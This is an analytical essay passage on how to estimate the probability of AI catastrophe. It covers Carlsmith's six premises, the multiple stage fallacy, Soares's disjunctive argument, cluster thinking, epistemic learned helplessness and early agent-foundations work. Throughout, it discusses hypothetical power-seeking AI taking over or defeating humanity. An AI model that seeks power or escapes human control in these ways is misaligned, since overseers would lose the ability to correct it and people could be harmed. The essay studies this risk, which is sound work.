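
The people who expected fast progress have done better than the superforecasters so far. That should count in their favour when they forecast the next few years, but a forecast of catastrophe also depends on what powerful AI would do. Suppose one person thinks superintelligence would have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, and another thinks 1%. If both raise their chance of superintelligence by 2030 from 20% to 60%, their estimates of the resulting risk triple, from 6% to 18% for the first person and from 0.2% to 0.6% for the second. The first person's estimate is still thirty times the second's.

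Christiano gives separate estimates for whether AI could take over and whether it will. In an interview with Patel (2026), Christiano, who has since joined OpenAI's board, gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his estimate that AI has about a 10% chance of taking over next year. If a takeover requires AI that powerful, the two figures suggest he sees roughly a 30% chance of one once such AI exists. Kokotajlo corrected Patel for describing him as expecting AI to kill everyone within a few years. He thinks people will probably lose control of AI unless companies slow down a lot, but he doesn't think everyone will probably be dead in a couple of years.

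In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economist Noah Smith doubts that safety debates should focus so much on an intelligence explosion. Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagree about how future AIs will treat people. Today's AIs are mostly nice to their users, and the two researchers differ over how much we can infer from that about AIs that vastly outnumber and outthink us. They are arguing about whether those AIs would belong to the same reference class as today's.

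## How much confidence a long argument can bear

A forecast based on a model of the case usually needs several things to be true at once. For AI to take over, someone has to build a system powerful enough to do it, the system has to pursue something its makers didn't intend, and people have to fail to stop it. When a conclusion depends on every step of an argument, it can't be more likely than the least likely step, and with many steps it is usually much less likely. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all ten are true is about 35%.

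The Sequences warned readers about the conjunction fallacy, which is the mistake of judging two claims together to be more probable than one of them alone. In one study, people rated a tennis player as more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set. That example combined only two claims, and an argument about superintelligence can depend on dozens.

The multiplication is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps are true. One LessWrong reader's example is a jar of jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue. The chance that the first bean is blue is one in three. If it is blue, the next 99 must be blue, so the chance of drawing 100 blue beans is also one in three. Multiplying a third by itself 100 times would wrongly give practically zero.

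### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) uses this arithmetic to estimate the chance that AI would destroy humanity's long-term potential by 2070. Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, and that also make plans and understand what they could gain from power over people.

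| Premise, assuming that the ones above it are true | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
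| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% estimates lower the total the most. Carlsmith gave the third premise 40% partly because he expected testing to expose many dangerous systems before anyone released them. On the fifth, he noted that a trillion dollars of damage is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of ending human control. People might respond to damage on that scale by recalling products, passing laws or banning some systems.

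He called the estimate unstable. With low and high figures for every premise, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. Raising just the two 40% figures to 57% each would be enough to double the product. Reviewers of the report who gave their own numbers reached estimates from 0.00002% to over 77%.

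The product is also a lower bound, because the conclusion could be true even if one of the premises is false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith thought such cases might add a percentage point or two. Kokotajlo, one of the reviewers, gave six probabilities that multiply to 44% but put the overall risk at 65%. He objected, among other things, that the report might be committing the multiple stage fallacy.

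### The multiple stage fallacy

Yudkowsky coined the term "multiple stage fallacy" for making a claim look unlikely by splitting it into many stages and giving each too low a probability. His main example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination and gave each a 50% chance, which makes about 2% overall. By the following March, Trump had passed the first four. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 74%.

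Yudkowsky thinks Silver went wrong by not imagining what he would believe about Trump after seeing him win four times. Knowing to do this isn't enough, because people change their minds less when they imagine a surprise than when they see one. The LessWrong wiki entry *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that Silver's 2% may have been reasonable at the time, since he could have reached the same figure by giving the first four stages about 40% each and the last two a combined 74%. His forecast for the nomination should be judged separately from his forecast for a Trump who was already winning.

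People often make the problem worse by also treating a stage as necessary when there are other ways around it, and by avoiding probabilities close to 0 or 1. If they avoid such probabilities, anyone can make a claim look unlikely by adding more stages. Readers of the Sequences may be especially prone to avoiding them because they learned that things people call 90% likely often happen less than 90% of the time. Yet after the first four stages, the market price implied roughly a 90% chance that Trump would get enough delegates and an 80% chance that he would then win at the convention.

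Yudkowsky also called one estimate of the chance that cryonics will work "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Jeff Kaufman, who made the estimate, replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that at each step he had assumed all the earlier steps had gone well, and had said so in a footnote. He had wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the answer had passed a threshold he set in advance, so he was not looking for reasons to say no.

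Even so, Kaufman may not have adjusted his later steps enough. One reader calculated from his numbers about a 3% chance of someone getting frozen and staying frozen properly. If that happened, it might be because cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make it more likely that someone had developed a way to revive people. Kaufman accepts this as a weakness of the method and a reason to take its predictions less seriously.

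But he thinks it usually beats guessing the answer all at once. Businesses use it to predict how many people who see an offer will buy, and he says their estimates do pretty well. A former forecaster on the Good Judgment Project recalled that the project's top forecasters used it all the time. These are better examples than AI because a business can count how many customers complete each step, and tournament forecasters learn their scores. Carlsmith had no such record for any of his premises.

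Carlsmith had anticipated the objection. He tried a version with only three premises, which also came to about 5%, though he admitted he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. In a discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, he added that not splitting a claim into premises can hide how many things it requires. The claim "AI will probably take over" still depends on those steps, but nobody can check them if they aren't stated.

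Nate Soares filled in the three-premise version too, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People can build the systems by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% |
| The unsafe ones cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| All three | 5% | 77% |

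Soares thought even 77% was a bit low, and suspected that he hadn't fully corrected for the multiple stage fallacy. His total is about 17 times Carlsmith's. The first premise accounts for very little of that difference, the second for a factor of 2.7 and the third for a factor of nearly five. Comparing the premises, and not just the totals of 5% and 77%, shows that they mostly disagree about whether people could build safe systems or contain unsafe ones, and much less about when the technology will arrive.

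### Turning the charge on arguments for doom

In an invented dialogue on LessWrong, a pessimist called Doomimir tells an optimist called Simplicia that perhaps two dozen things will change between the time when AI is too weak to overthrow us and the time when it isn't. Doomimir says that engineers will have to deal with all of them on the first try, and that people can't do that. Simplicia asks whether this is the multiple stage fallacy.

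Suppose a claim really has a 90% chance of being true, and someone splits it into 24 steps. If they treat the steps as independent and give each a 95% chance, which sounds generous, they get 29%. To get back to 90%, they would have to give every step about 99.6%, and few people would be that confident about all 24. Splitting a claim this way can lower the estimate for "the AI will be safe" just as easily as for "the AI will kill us".

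Simplicia compares Doomimir's argument to a proof that nobody could build an AI that makes attractive pictures, because it would have to get hands, birds, composition and colour all right. But these problems aren't independent, and one system learned to solve them all. One reader objected that the first image generators were terrible, and that engineers could easily improve them over many attempts because a bad picture does no harm. That is a fair objection to the analogy, since Doomimir worried about having only one try, but it doesn't show that his two dozen problems are independent.

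### Bentham's Bulldog's five stages

Bentham's Bulldog made a five-stage estimate in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, examined the estimate in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*.

| What could save us, if nothing above it has | Chance that it does | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
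| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| More sophisticated alignment methods work | 70% | 8.1% |
| A near miss leads people to shut the AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI isn't able to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple stage fallacy and denied committing it, on the grounds that each probability assumes the earlier safeguards have failed. The review contrasts this with Silver's forecast, where a candidate who had won several contests was likely to win the next. Even if ordinary training fails, it isn't obvious that better methods will fail too. The review adds that five stages, each with a 90% chance of going wrong, would still leave only a 59% chance of disaster.

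Harms replies that you can say you have assumed the earlier stages without having imagined them properly. He objects most to the review's remark about taking the outside view on each step. Suppose someone estimates humanity's chance of surviving superintelligence for the next hundred years by considering each year separately. They know nothing in particular about 2093, so they give humanity a 99% chance of surviving that year. Doing this for every year produces a 63% chance that superintelligence kills everyone, which nobody had any real reason to believe.

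If ordinary training fails, that is some evidence that alignment is hard, so more sophisticated methods should look less promising. It may also mean that people weren't being careful, which makes a prompt shutdown less likely. To use invented figures, lowering the chance of success from 70% to 40% for the more sophisticated methods and from 60% to 30% for a shutdown raises the final risk from 2.6% to about 9%. Correcting for the fallacy could therefore more than triple the estimate and still leave it far below Soares's.

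Harms also lists disasters that the five stages leave out. People could misuse an AI that does what they tell it to, a single rogue AI could threaten everyone even if most AIs were safe, or humans could gradually lose influence without any attack. Bentham's Bulldog had considered misuse separately and given it 8%, about three times the 2.6% risk from misalignment. Neither writer finds even that chance of losing everything reassuring. According to the review, those numbers make you much more likely to die from misaligned AI than in a car accident.

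### Is doom disjunctive?

A claim is disjunctive if any one of several things would make it true. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Soares argues that ruin is disjunctive because survival needs many things to go right. He says researchers have to find the lethal problems in time, a leading company has to recognise a real solution, governments can't get in the way, and nobody can leak the technology to less careful rivals. He complained that people thought he was predicting a long series of unlucky events. He puts the chance of ruin in our lifetimes at over 90%.

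The same arithmetic applies to survival as to doom. If survival needs ten things and each has an 80% chance, the chance of survival is only 11%. At 95% each, it is 60%. Pessimists and sceptics can therefore each make the outcome they doubt look unlikely by listing requirements for it.

Soares anticipated this objection and accepted that the requirements are correlated, since a world that can solve one of these problems can probably solve others. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent enough to meet each of ten requirements with 95% probability, and a 90% chance that it would meet each with only 30% probability. Our chance of survival is then about 6%. Someone who averaged the two cases and treated the requirements as independent would give each a 36.5% chance and put our chance of survival at about 0.004%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate Soares's point that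 adding problems to the list can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about human competence.

The estimate therefore depends heavily on how competent humanity is. Soares points to the American government's response to COVID-19, which he says included banning private tests and confiscating protective equipment that states had bought. But Carlsmith gives examples of restraint, such as that countries have avoided human cloning and that fewer have built nuclear weapons than he thinks he would have predicted in 1950. A handful of cases like these can't justify much confidence in either direction.

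A disjunctive argument also has premises. Each item on the list has to be enough to cause disaster by itself, and Soares concedes that some aren't, because a very good technical solution might make up for a badly run company. A commenter called titotal found a larger gap, which is that the argument depends on an unstated premise that an early rogue AI would almost certainly defeat us. Titotal also pointed out that an AI could do things we don't want without causing extinction.

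Rob Bensinger, who had helped Soares edit the post, answered that humans are not very intelligent compared with what is possible. Most people can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads, and AlphaGo Zero surpassed 2,500 years of human thinking about Go after about 72 hours of self-play. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) makes a similar point about AI that can do science and engineering. Such an AI could have many advantages, including speed and mathematical ability, and any one might be enough for it to outperform people quickly.

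This last step really is disjunctive, because an AI that was much faster than us wouldn't also need to be better at mathematics. But an AI could outperform people at science without being able to defeat them. Go has fixed rules, and AlphaGo Zero could play as many games as it needed, whereas Carlsmith notes that some science needs laboratories, workers and slow physical experiments. Soares thinks an AI could quickly design microscopic machines that kill everyone, and that a 90% finished design would be far less than 90% as useful as a complete one. Carlsmith replied that the first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet, and that aeroplanes then improved over many years. If dangerous AI improves like that, people will see weaker versions fail before they face one that can defeat them.

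### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even carefully multiplying the probabilities of an argument's steps leaves out the possibility that the whole argument is mistaken. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, a LessWrong post, describes an imaginary election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Nobody should be that confident in the result, and most of their doubt should come from the chance that the model is flawed rather than the one in a billion chance it gives the incumbent of losing.

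Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this into a formula while studying fears that particle accelerators might destroy the world:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)

A safety report can only estimate the risk of catastrophe on the assumption that its own reasoning is correct. Suppose a report puts this risk at one in a billion, but you think there is a one in a thousand chance that it contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw alone contributes a risk of one in a million, so the total risk is about a thousand times the report's estimate.

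The chance that the report's argument is flawed is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose of a drug wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on it. NASA lost a spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

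The correction matters most for extreme probabilities, lowering very high estimates and raising very low ones. Suppose one person's argument gives a 99% chance of doom and another's gives 2.6%. Both accept a 20% chance that their own argument is badly flawed, and both think the risk would be 10% in that case. The pessimist should come down to 81% and the optimist should go up to 4.1%. With 50% in place of 10%, they would end up at 89% and 12%.

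You can't use an argument to estimate how likely disaster is if that argument is wrong, so this fallback figure has to come from elsewhere, such as surveys of experts or a reference class. For a particle accelerator, most people would agree that the figure is tiny, because only a few speculative theories suggest danger. For AI, people disagree about the figure. Someone who thinks that building a more capable species is dangerous by default will choose a much higher number than someone who thinks AI is a normal technology.

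A second argument helps if it doesn't share the first one's flaws. If two independent safety arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is one in a million. Two arguments that rely on the same doubtful assumption provide much less protection, even if their conclusions agree.

### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Karnofsky had a different way of limiting the damage from one bad argument. In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, he distinguished two ways of making decisions. In sequence thinking, you use a single model of the world to break a decision into questions, take your best guess at each, and accept whatever follows. In cluster thinking, you ask what several different perspectives recommend and weigh their answers, so that a very uncertain perspective can't have much influence, however dramatic its conclusion.

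Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker estimates the lives each would save per dollar, then reduces both figures for uncertainty. In Karnofsky's example, the vaccine charity's figure is halved twice, to a quarter of the original. The space charity's is cut by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% in turn, to one part in 8,000. The space charity still wins if its first estimate was more than 2,000 times the vaccine charity's, as it easily can be when the calculation counts everyone who might ever live in space. A cluster thinker counts the large number as one uncertain point in favour of the space charity, but chooses the vaccine charity because it has a stronger organisation, more support from experts and a better track record for charities of its type.

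Karnofsky thinks cluster thinking leads to better decisions. A chain of probabilities gives a useless answer if you forgot a step, or if you put 50% on something that should have been 0.001%. He also compares cluster thinking to the best forecasting systems, which combine several models and don't let one extreme result decide everything. Another of his examples is a drunk person who has found a clever argument for jumping from a height. That person needs a rule that limits how much any of their arguments can influence what they do, because they would still be drunk while trying to correct the numbers.

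But he also wrote that the world needs more sequence thinking. It shows people exactly where they disagree, and it can lead to ideas that conventional wisdom would have ruled out. He thought people who relied on it often asked naive questions about an unfamiliar subject but eventually understood it more deeply than others. Some chains of reasoning are reliable enough to act on, as in engineering, where people understand every step. He admitted that he had at first dismissed several ideas, including some about global catastrophic risks, as naive chains of logic, and later found that people had researched them more thoroughly than he realised. He tried to use sequence thinking to explore a question and cluster thinking to make the final choice.

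In the comments, Robert Wiblin imagined a cluster thinker who already gives the space charity full marks for potential impact when scientists discover that the universe is 10^22 times larger than anyone thought. The charity can't score any higher, so the decision stays the same. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking would go wrong less often, but that its failures would come in the cases that matter most. Nick Beckstead worried that several trivial objections, such as that an action would be rude or against company policy, could outweigh one uncertain warning about a nuclear meltdown. Karnofsky thought that ignoring the discovery about the universe wasn't necessarily irrational, and argued that cluster thinking could do better on average as well as go wrong less often.

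Cluster thinking also doesn't produce a P(doom). Karnofsky says it often helps people decide what to do without settling what they should believe, and for many decisions about AI that may be enough. The survey of AI researchers, Carlsmith's argument and the comparison with a new species all suggest that the risk is serious enough for some people to spend their careers on it, even though they imply different levels of risk. Drastic measures need more support than that. Karnofsky thought that the more harmful an action is in the short run, the more reliable the case for it has to be, and that a larger claimed benefit doesn't make up for a less reliable case.

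This can frustrate people who have built a long argument, because a cluster thinker may find nothing wrong with it and still give it little weight. Scott Alexander calls a similar attitude epistemic learned helplessness. Karnofsky advises anyone facing this response to make the argument less uncertain, either by finding better evidence for a step that both sides accept or by reaching the same conclusion in a completely different way.

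## When not to believe an argument one cannot refute

Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013, reposted in 2019) starts with a friend complaining that many people lack the basic skill of believing arguments. The friend thought people should accept the conclusion of a valid argument even if they don't like it. In the original version, which was discussed on LessWrong, the friend also said that a good part of CFAR's purpose was to find or create people who could do this. Alexander agreed at first, but a few hours later decided it was a terrible idea.

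Alexander learned from pseudohistory not to believe an argument just because he could not refute it. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who believed that a comet from Jupiter had nearly hit the Earth, caused the plagues of Egypt and then become the planet Venus (Turney 2012, reviewing *The Pseudoscience Wars*). Velikovsky's book seemed so obviously correct that Alexander barely bothered to look for rebuttals. When he read some, they seemed devastating. Then he read the replies to the rebuttals and felt silly for having doubted Velikovsky. This went on for several more rounds.

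He escaped by reading other cranks. They variously traced the story of Noah's Flood to the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation and tsunamis from a meteor strike, and each seemed to have practically proved it. At most one of these four could be right, so his sense of being convinced was wrong at least three times out of four. He could work that out without knowing which explanation, if any, was true. Learning enough to judge for himself would have taken decades, so he decided to believe the professors of archaeology and ignore arguments against them, including ones he couldn't answer.

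Alexander still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, except when he meets "infamously deceptive arguments in fields I know little about". He thinks less educated people should be more cautious, because politicians, crooked businessmen and charming partners could talk them into anything. He says acting on surprising arguments is the wrong strategy for 99% of people, 99% of the time, or at least the last skill they should learn. He also approves of doctors who ignore exciting new studies until others have repeated and reviewed them, since many medical studies turn out to be wrong.

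Alexander doesn't want everyone to dismiss strange arguments, though. If nobody took them seriously, nobody would discover that a basic belief was wrong, or defend the discovery until ordinary people began to consider it. He accepts that the people who can do this are also more likely to become homeopaths or terrorists. The essay doesn't explain how to tell whether you should be one of them, and people who overrate their own judgement are the most likely to decide that they should.

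### How much a convincing argument is worth

Alexander says that ignoring such arguments is the correct Bayesian response. If false claims come with arguments just as convincing as those for true ones, being convinced tells you nothing. Bayes's theorem in odds form shows how much it tells you in less extreme cases:

odds after the argument = odds before × P(convincing argument | claim true) / P(convincing argument | claim false)

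The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose you give a surprising claim a 2% chance of being true (odds of 1:49) and then hear the best argument for it. The table uses invented figures for a subject you know well and for ancient history, where clever cranks have spent their lives improving their arguments.

| | A subject you know well | Ancient history |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the argument convinces you if the claim is true | 90% | 90% |
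| Chance that it convinces you if the claim is false | 5% | 75% |
| Likelihood ratio | 18 | 1.2 |
| Your credence if it convinces you | 27% | 2.4% |
| Your credence if it doesn't | 0.2% | 0.8% |

In ancient history, even most false claims come with convincing arguments, so a convincing argument should hardly change your mind, but an unconvincing one should more than halve your credence in the claim. Someone who refuses to listen at all loses that information.

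Hearing more arguments helps less than it seems to. Ten independent arguments with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 each would raise your credence from 2% to 11%. But ten chapters by the same skilled author aren't independent, since whatever makes one persuasive probably makes the others persuasive too.

If few unorthodox claims are true, even a good judge should expect most of the ones they find convincing to be false. If ten out of 1,000 such claims are true, someone who is convinced by 90% of true claims and 5% of false ones (a ratio of 18) would be convinced by about nine true claims and 50 false ones. Only about 15% of the claims that convinced them would be true, for the same reason that most women with a positive mammogram don't have cancer.

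LessWrong readers suggested that unorthodox arguments often sound better than orthodox ones because people rarely hear the weak unorthodox ones, which nobody is persuaded to repeat, and because defenders of the orthodox view are often unprepared. One reader expected to lose a debate about plate tectonics to someone who believes the Earth is shrinking, because only the other person would have studied the evidence.

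Another reader objected that Alexander's Bayesian remark only restates his ignorance of the subject. That is mostly right, but it's useful to know how ignorant you are. The likelihood ratio depends on the listener as well as the field, and it would be much higher for an archaeologist reading Velikovsky than it was for Alexander.

Alexander also goes further than his own reasoning supports when he says he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the other person is right. Someone who sticks with a prior of 2% still thinks there is a one in fifty chance that the other person is right. A chance that small makes little practical difference in ancient history, but it matters when being wrong could be disastrous.

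### The opposite ideal

Alexander was arguing against "taking ideas seriously," which rationalists admired. LessWrong's page on the term describes it as the skill or habit of noticing when a new idea should have major ramifications. According to the page, this lets people act on the idea sooner but can also leave them vulnerable to convincing arguments that are wrong.

Will Newsome's post *Taking Ideas Seriously* (2010) argues that when you change one belief, you should also change every other belief that depends on it. Newsome's model was Yudkowsky, who saw that the Singularity, the idea that superhuman AI would transform the world, affected everything else he believed. Newsome thought most people who read about it would find it neat and go on to study string theory. He criticised AI researchers who knew that no god would protect humanity but never concluded that their own work might be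 dangerous. He later withdrew his endorsement of the post.

Most people compartmentalise, holding a belief without letting it affect the rest of their lives. In *Making your explicit reasoning trustworthy*, Anna Salamon points out how odd people would look if they stopped. A Christian might rejoice when a child died and went to heaven, and someone "99% confident" about an election might bet their life savings on it. She thinks the beliefs of Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who became the Unabomber, were no crazier than most people's, but he was unusually prone to act on them. Some groups on the fringes of the rationalist community have since done serious harm by acting on strange arguments.

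One of Newsome's readers compared the mind to a warship, which has compartments so that one hole doesn't sink it. Another replied that compartments would be a bad design if small holes were common and the crew never fixed them as long as only one compartment flooded. Keeping beliefs separate limits the damage from a false one, but it also makes it harder to notice that the belief is false.

Learned helplessness protects people earlier than compartmentalising does, because Alexander doesn't accept the conclusion, whereas a compartmentaliser accepts it and carries on as before. Learned helplessness also requires less than epistemic modesty, because people can decline to be moved by an argument even when there are no experts to follow.

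In *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, the philosopher Michael Huemer argues, much as Lewis does, that ordinary people should usually defer to experts on public controversies. If the experts agree and you study the arguments yourself, you will either reach their conclusion and gain nothing, or disagree and probably be wrong. If the experts disagree, you are unlikely to do better, so he concludes that you should suspend judgement.

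Huemer also imagines a student who has passed a course in critical thinking, studied a hard question in ethics and reached a firm answer. Few professors would adopt the answer on the student's word. Huemer asks why they tell the student to rely on reasoning that they don't trust themselves. One reply is that students need practice, but that doesn't justify believing the answer they reach.

Huemer's advice that laypeople defer to experts seems to undermine itself. Most philosophers recommend critical thinking, so a layperson who defers to them should reject his paper. He answers that he is addressing the experts, who have to judge his argument on its merits before anyone can defer to them about it.

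Another philosopher, Jeremy Fantl, defends being closed-minded when you already know the answer. For example, one trick "proves" that 1 = 2 by hiding a division by zero. Someone who can't find the bad step still knows that the conclusion is false. According to a review of Fantl's book *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, the best explanation for such an argument is often that somebody clever has made a misleading case against something true. He considers this view modest because people who hold it admit how easily they can miss a flaw. But it only helps people who know the answer, and nobody knows what superintelligent machines would do as surely as everyone knows that 1 isn't 2.

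### What the rule costs

If you stop responding to arguments, you keep whatever you believed before, whether or not you had good reasons for it. Alexander acknowledges that in some circles the claim that astrology doesn't work sounds weird. Someone in such a circle who followed his advice would keep believing in astrology. Yudkowsky had warned about this in *The Bottom Line*, where he wrote that "My opponent is a clever arguer" is itself a clever argument for someone determined to keep their old beliefs.

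A partial remedy is to apply the same discount to the arguments that led you to your present view. If a convincing argument about ancient history has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, then the arguments that made you a Velikovskian were also weak evidence, and you should go back to what you would have believed without them. This is hard to do with beliefs you grew up with, because you may never have heard an argument for them.

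The rule would also have kept people from noticing the risk from AI, since those who worked on it early had to take a strange argument seriously when few experts did. But a fair test of taking strange arguments seriously has to include the other arguments this policy would have led them to accept. Newsome's list of ideas that deserved more attention also included cryonics, world economic collapse and molecular nanotechnology, and Yudkowsky's early forecasts about nanotechnology were badly wrong.

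In the comments on the 2013 post, a reader called komponisto argued that most people already ignore arguments too much. He would accept some extra homeopaths and terrorists in exchange for a more rational population. Alexander thought there would be many new homeopaths and terrorists for each person whose thinking improved, but neither of them had data on this.

Another danger is that the attitude spreads to other subjects. Someone who has been fooled about ancient history has reason to distrust their own judgment there, but the memory of being fooled can make any difficult subject feel hopeless. An alignment researcher who thinks "this seems right, but so did Velikovsky" at every step will never follow an idea far enough to find out whether it works. Alexander's restriction to fields he knows little about is therefore essential to his advice, and people who like the phrase "epistemic learned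 helplessness" can easily forget it.

### When to trust yourself

The best reason to trust your judgement in a field is that you have tested it there. In *Contra Kavanagh On Fideism*, Alexander defends having written 25,000 words on ivermectin, a drug some people promoted as a COVID-19 treatment. About thirty studies had supported it, and he wanted to understand why they were wrong. He says cases where experts agree are good practice, because you can compare your conclusion with theirs and look for your mistake if the two differ.

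You could use such cases to estimate your own likelihood ratio. Suppose you read the best arguments for 20 claims that turned out to be true and 20 that turned out to be false, without knowing which were which. If you are convinced of 18 of the true claims and 15 of the false ones, your ratio is 1.2. If you are convinced of 18 true claims and only one false one, your ratio is 18, although a single case is too few to measure the error rate well. Not knowing the answers is important because certainty makes bad arguments easy to resist. Alexander told a reader that creationist arguments had never tempted him, because he was so sure of evolution that he saw even the good ones as skilful sophistry. His success at resisting them is little evidence of how well he would do on an open question.

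The same essay says he believed in Atlantis as a teenager. While scuba diving, he had seen what looked like giant underwater pyramids, and the sceptics he read called believers stupid or racist without explaining what he had seen. He changed his mind after learning how natural processes can produce artificial-looking rocks and noticing that the Atlantis books contradicted each other. Telling him to ignore clever arguments wouldn't have helped, since he was already convinced.

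Expertise can justify an exception too, and so can evidence that the experts haven't done their job. Huemer allows people to think for themselves if the question isn't too hard and many experts haven't seriously tried to answer it, perhaps because they are biased. But he adds that people need a reason to think they are less biased than the experts.

An easier option is to check the claim in ways that don't depend on the persuasive person. One reader of the 2013 post no longer felt helpless about strange claims, because she could usually check the arithmetic, see whether a study had 15 subjects or 15,000, and ask someone who worked in the field. For AI, she had read papers and textbooks and talked to friends who were AI researchers. Another reader replied that he knew people with science doctorates who sounded just as confident and thought global warming was a hoax. Asking researchers helps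 only if they have studied the question themselves.

Salamon recommends approaching a question from several directions, using different theories, data and experts. If the answers conflict, she says, people should notice that they're confused and look for more information, rather than give up or take a vote. She thinks this lets people explore an argument without fear, just as they can listen to a friend who is often wrong if they know when the friend tends to be wrong.

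### A newcomer and the case for AI catastrophe

Suppose someone outside the field reads a book arguing that superintelligent AI will probably kill everyone, and can't find anything wrong with it. Because they know little about machine learning and the author has been answering objections for twenty years, they should expect the book to be hard to refute even if its conclusion is false.

The newcomer might start from the 5% that the median researcher gave in the AI Impacts surveys. If they think they had a 90% chance of finding the book unanswerable if it were right, and a 60% chance if it were wrong, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and their credence should rise to about 7%. Even that may be too much, because some of the researchers had already heard the argument when they answered. If the newcomer then reads an equally skilful reply and can't refute that either, they should go back to about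 5%.

Reading the reply is also a version of Alexander's test with the rival cranks. Readers who find both books overwhelmingly convincing learn that feeling convinced isn't a good guide here, but if they can see that one author has dodged the other's main point, they learn that they can judge at least part of the dispute.

The newcomer can follow the principle and still take the risk seriously. A 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome is a good reason to support safety research, and they had that reason before they opened the book. Their position also differs from Alexander's with Velikovsky, because archaeologists reject Velikovsky, while some leading AI researchers share the author's concern. In 2005 a newcomer would have found no such support, and the same principle would probably have led them to dismiss the argument.

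Alexander's advice counts against doing something drastic because of one book, such as abandoning a degree or cutting off friends who disagree. Like cluster thinking, it lets the book's argument contribute to a decision without determining it. It also applies to arguments for complacency, so someone who thinks the idea is silly can't cite Alexander as a reason to discount the book and then conclude from the first clever essay they read that there is nothing to worry about.

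Many newcomers join a fellowship or move to a city where most of their friends work on AI safety, and they can often predict that this will make them more worried. Salamon argues that if you can predict what you'll believe in a few years, you should consider believing it now. One of her readers objected that immersion in almost any subject would change his beliefs, whether or not the subject had any merit. If a newcomer thinks a year in the community would raise their estimate of the risk to 50% even if the real risk were small, they shouldn't adopt that figure now, and they should be suspicious of it if they later come to hold it. They can be more confident in what they learn from experiments that could have gone the other way, such as a test of a training method they expected to make a model more honest.

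## The effect on how alignment research is done

Early alignment researchers could run very few experiments because the machines they worried about didn't exist. They worked mainly by argument, in essays, fictional dialogues and forum comments, some of which later became papers. Their thought experiments featured idealised agents with unlimited computing power, and they looked for results that would hold for any capable enough machine, however it was built.

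The habits in the Sequences suit research with little data. Someone who has learned to accept many-worlds without a new experiment, and to trust a causal model over a reference class, won't see a lack of data as a reason to stop. But the researchers may have had little choice. Nobody can test a superintelligence before one exists, and the academics who had laboratories weren't interested. Transformer quotes the AI researcher David Krueger as saying that most academics wrote alignment off as "very fringe" until quite recently.

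One LessWrong writer thinks Yudkowsky's wordy, metaphorical style made later research less rigorous, and compares some of it to the work of Jacques Lacan, a French psychoanalyst who used algebra to make his theories look rigorous. A reader replied that Yudkowsky's own technical articles are concise, and that Christiano and others don't write research in the style of the Sequences. The reader is probably right about the prose. The influence of the Sequences is easier to see in what researchers chose to study, especially in agent foundations, which starts from Yudkowsky's view that we are confused about what agents and goals are.

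### A proof that two programs will cooperate

In 2014, a group including Christiano and Yudkowsky published a result about the prisoner's dilemma that is a good example of agent foundations. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In their version, the players are computer programs that can read each other's code.

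A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would defect against a copy in which one variable had been renamed. The researchers studied a program called FairBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. As long as its rules of proof are sound, FairBot can't be exploited, because it never cooperates with a program that is going to defect against it.

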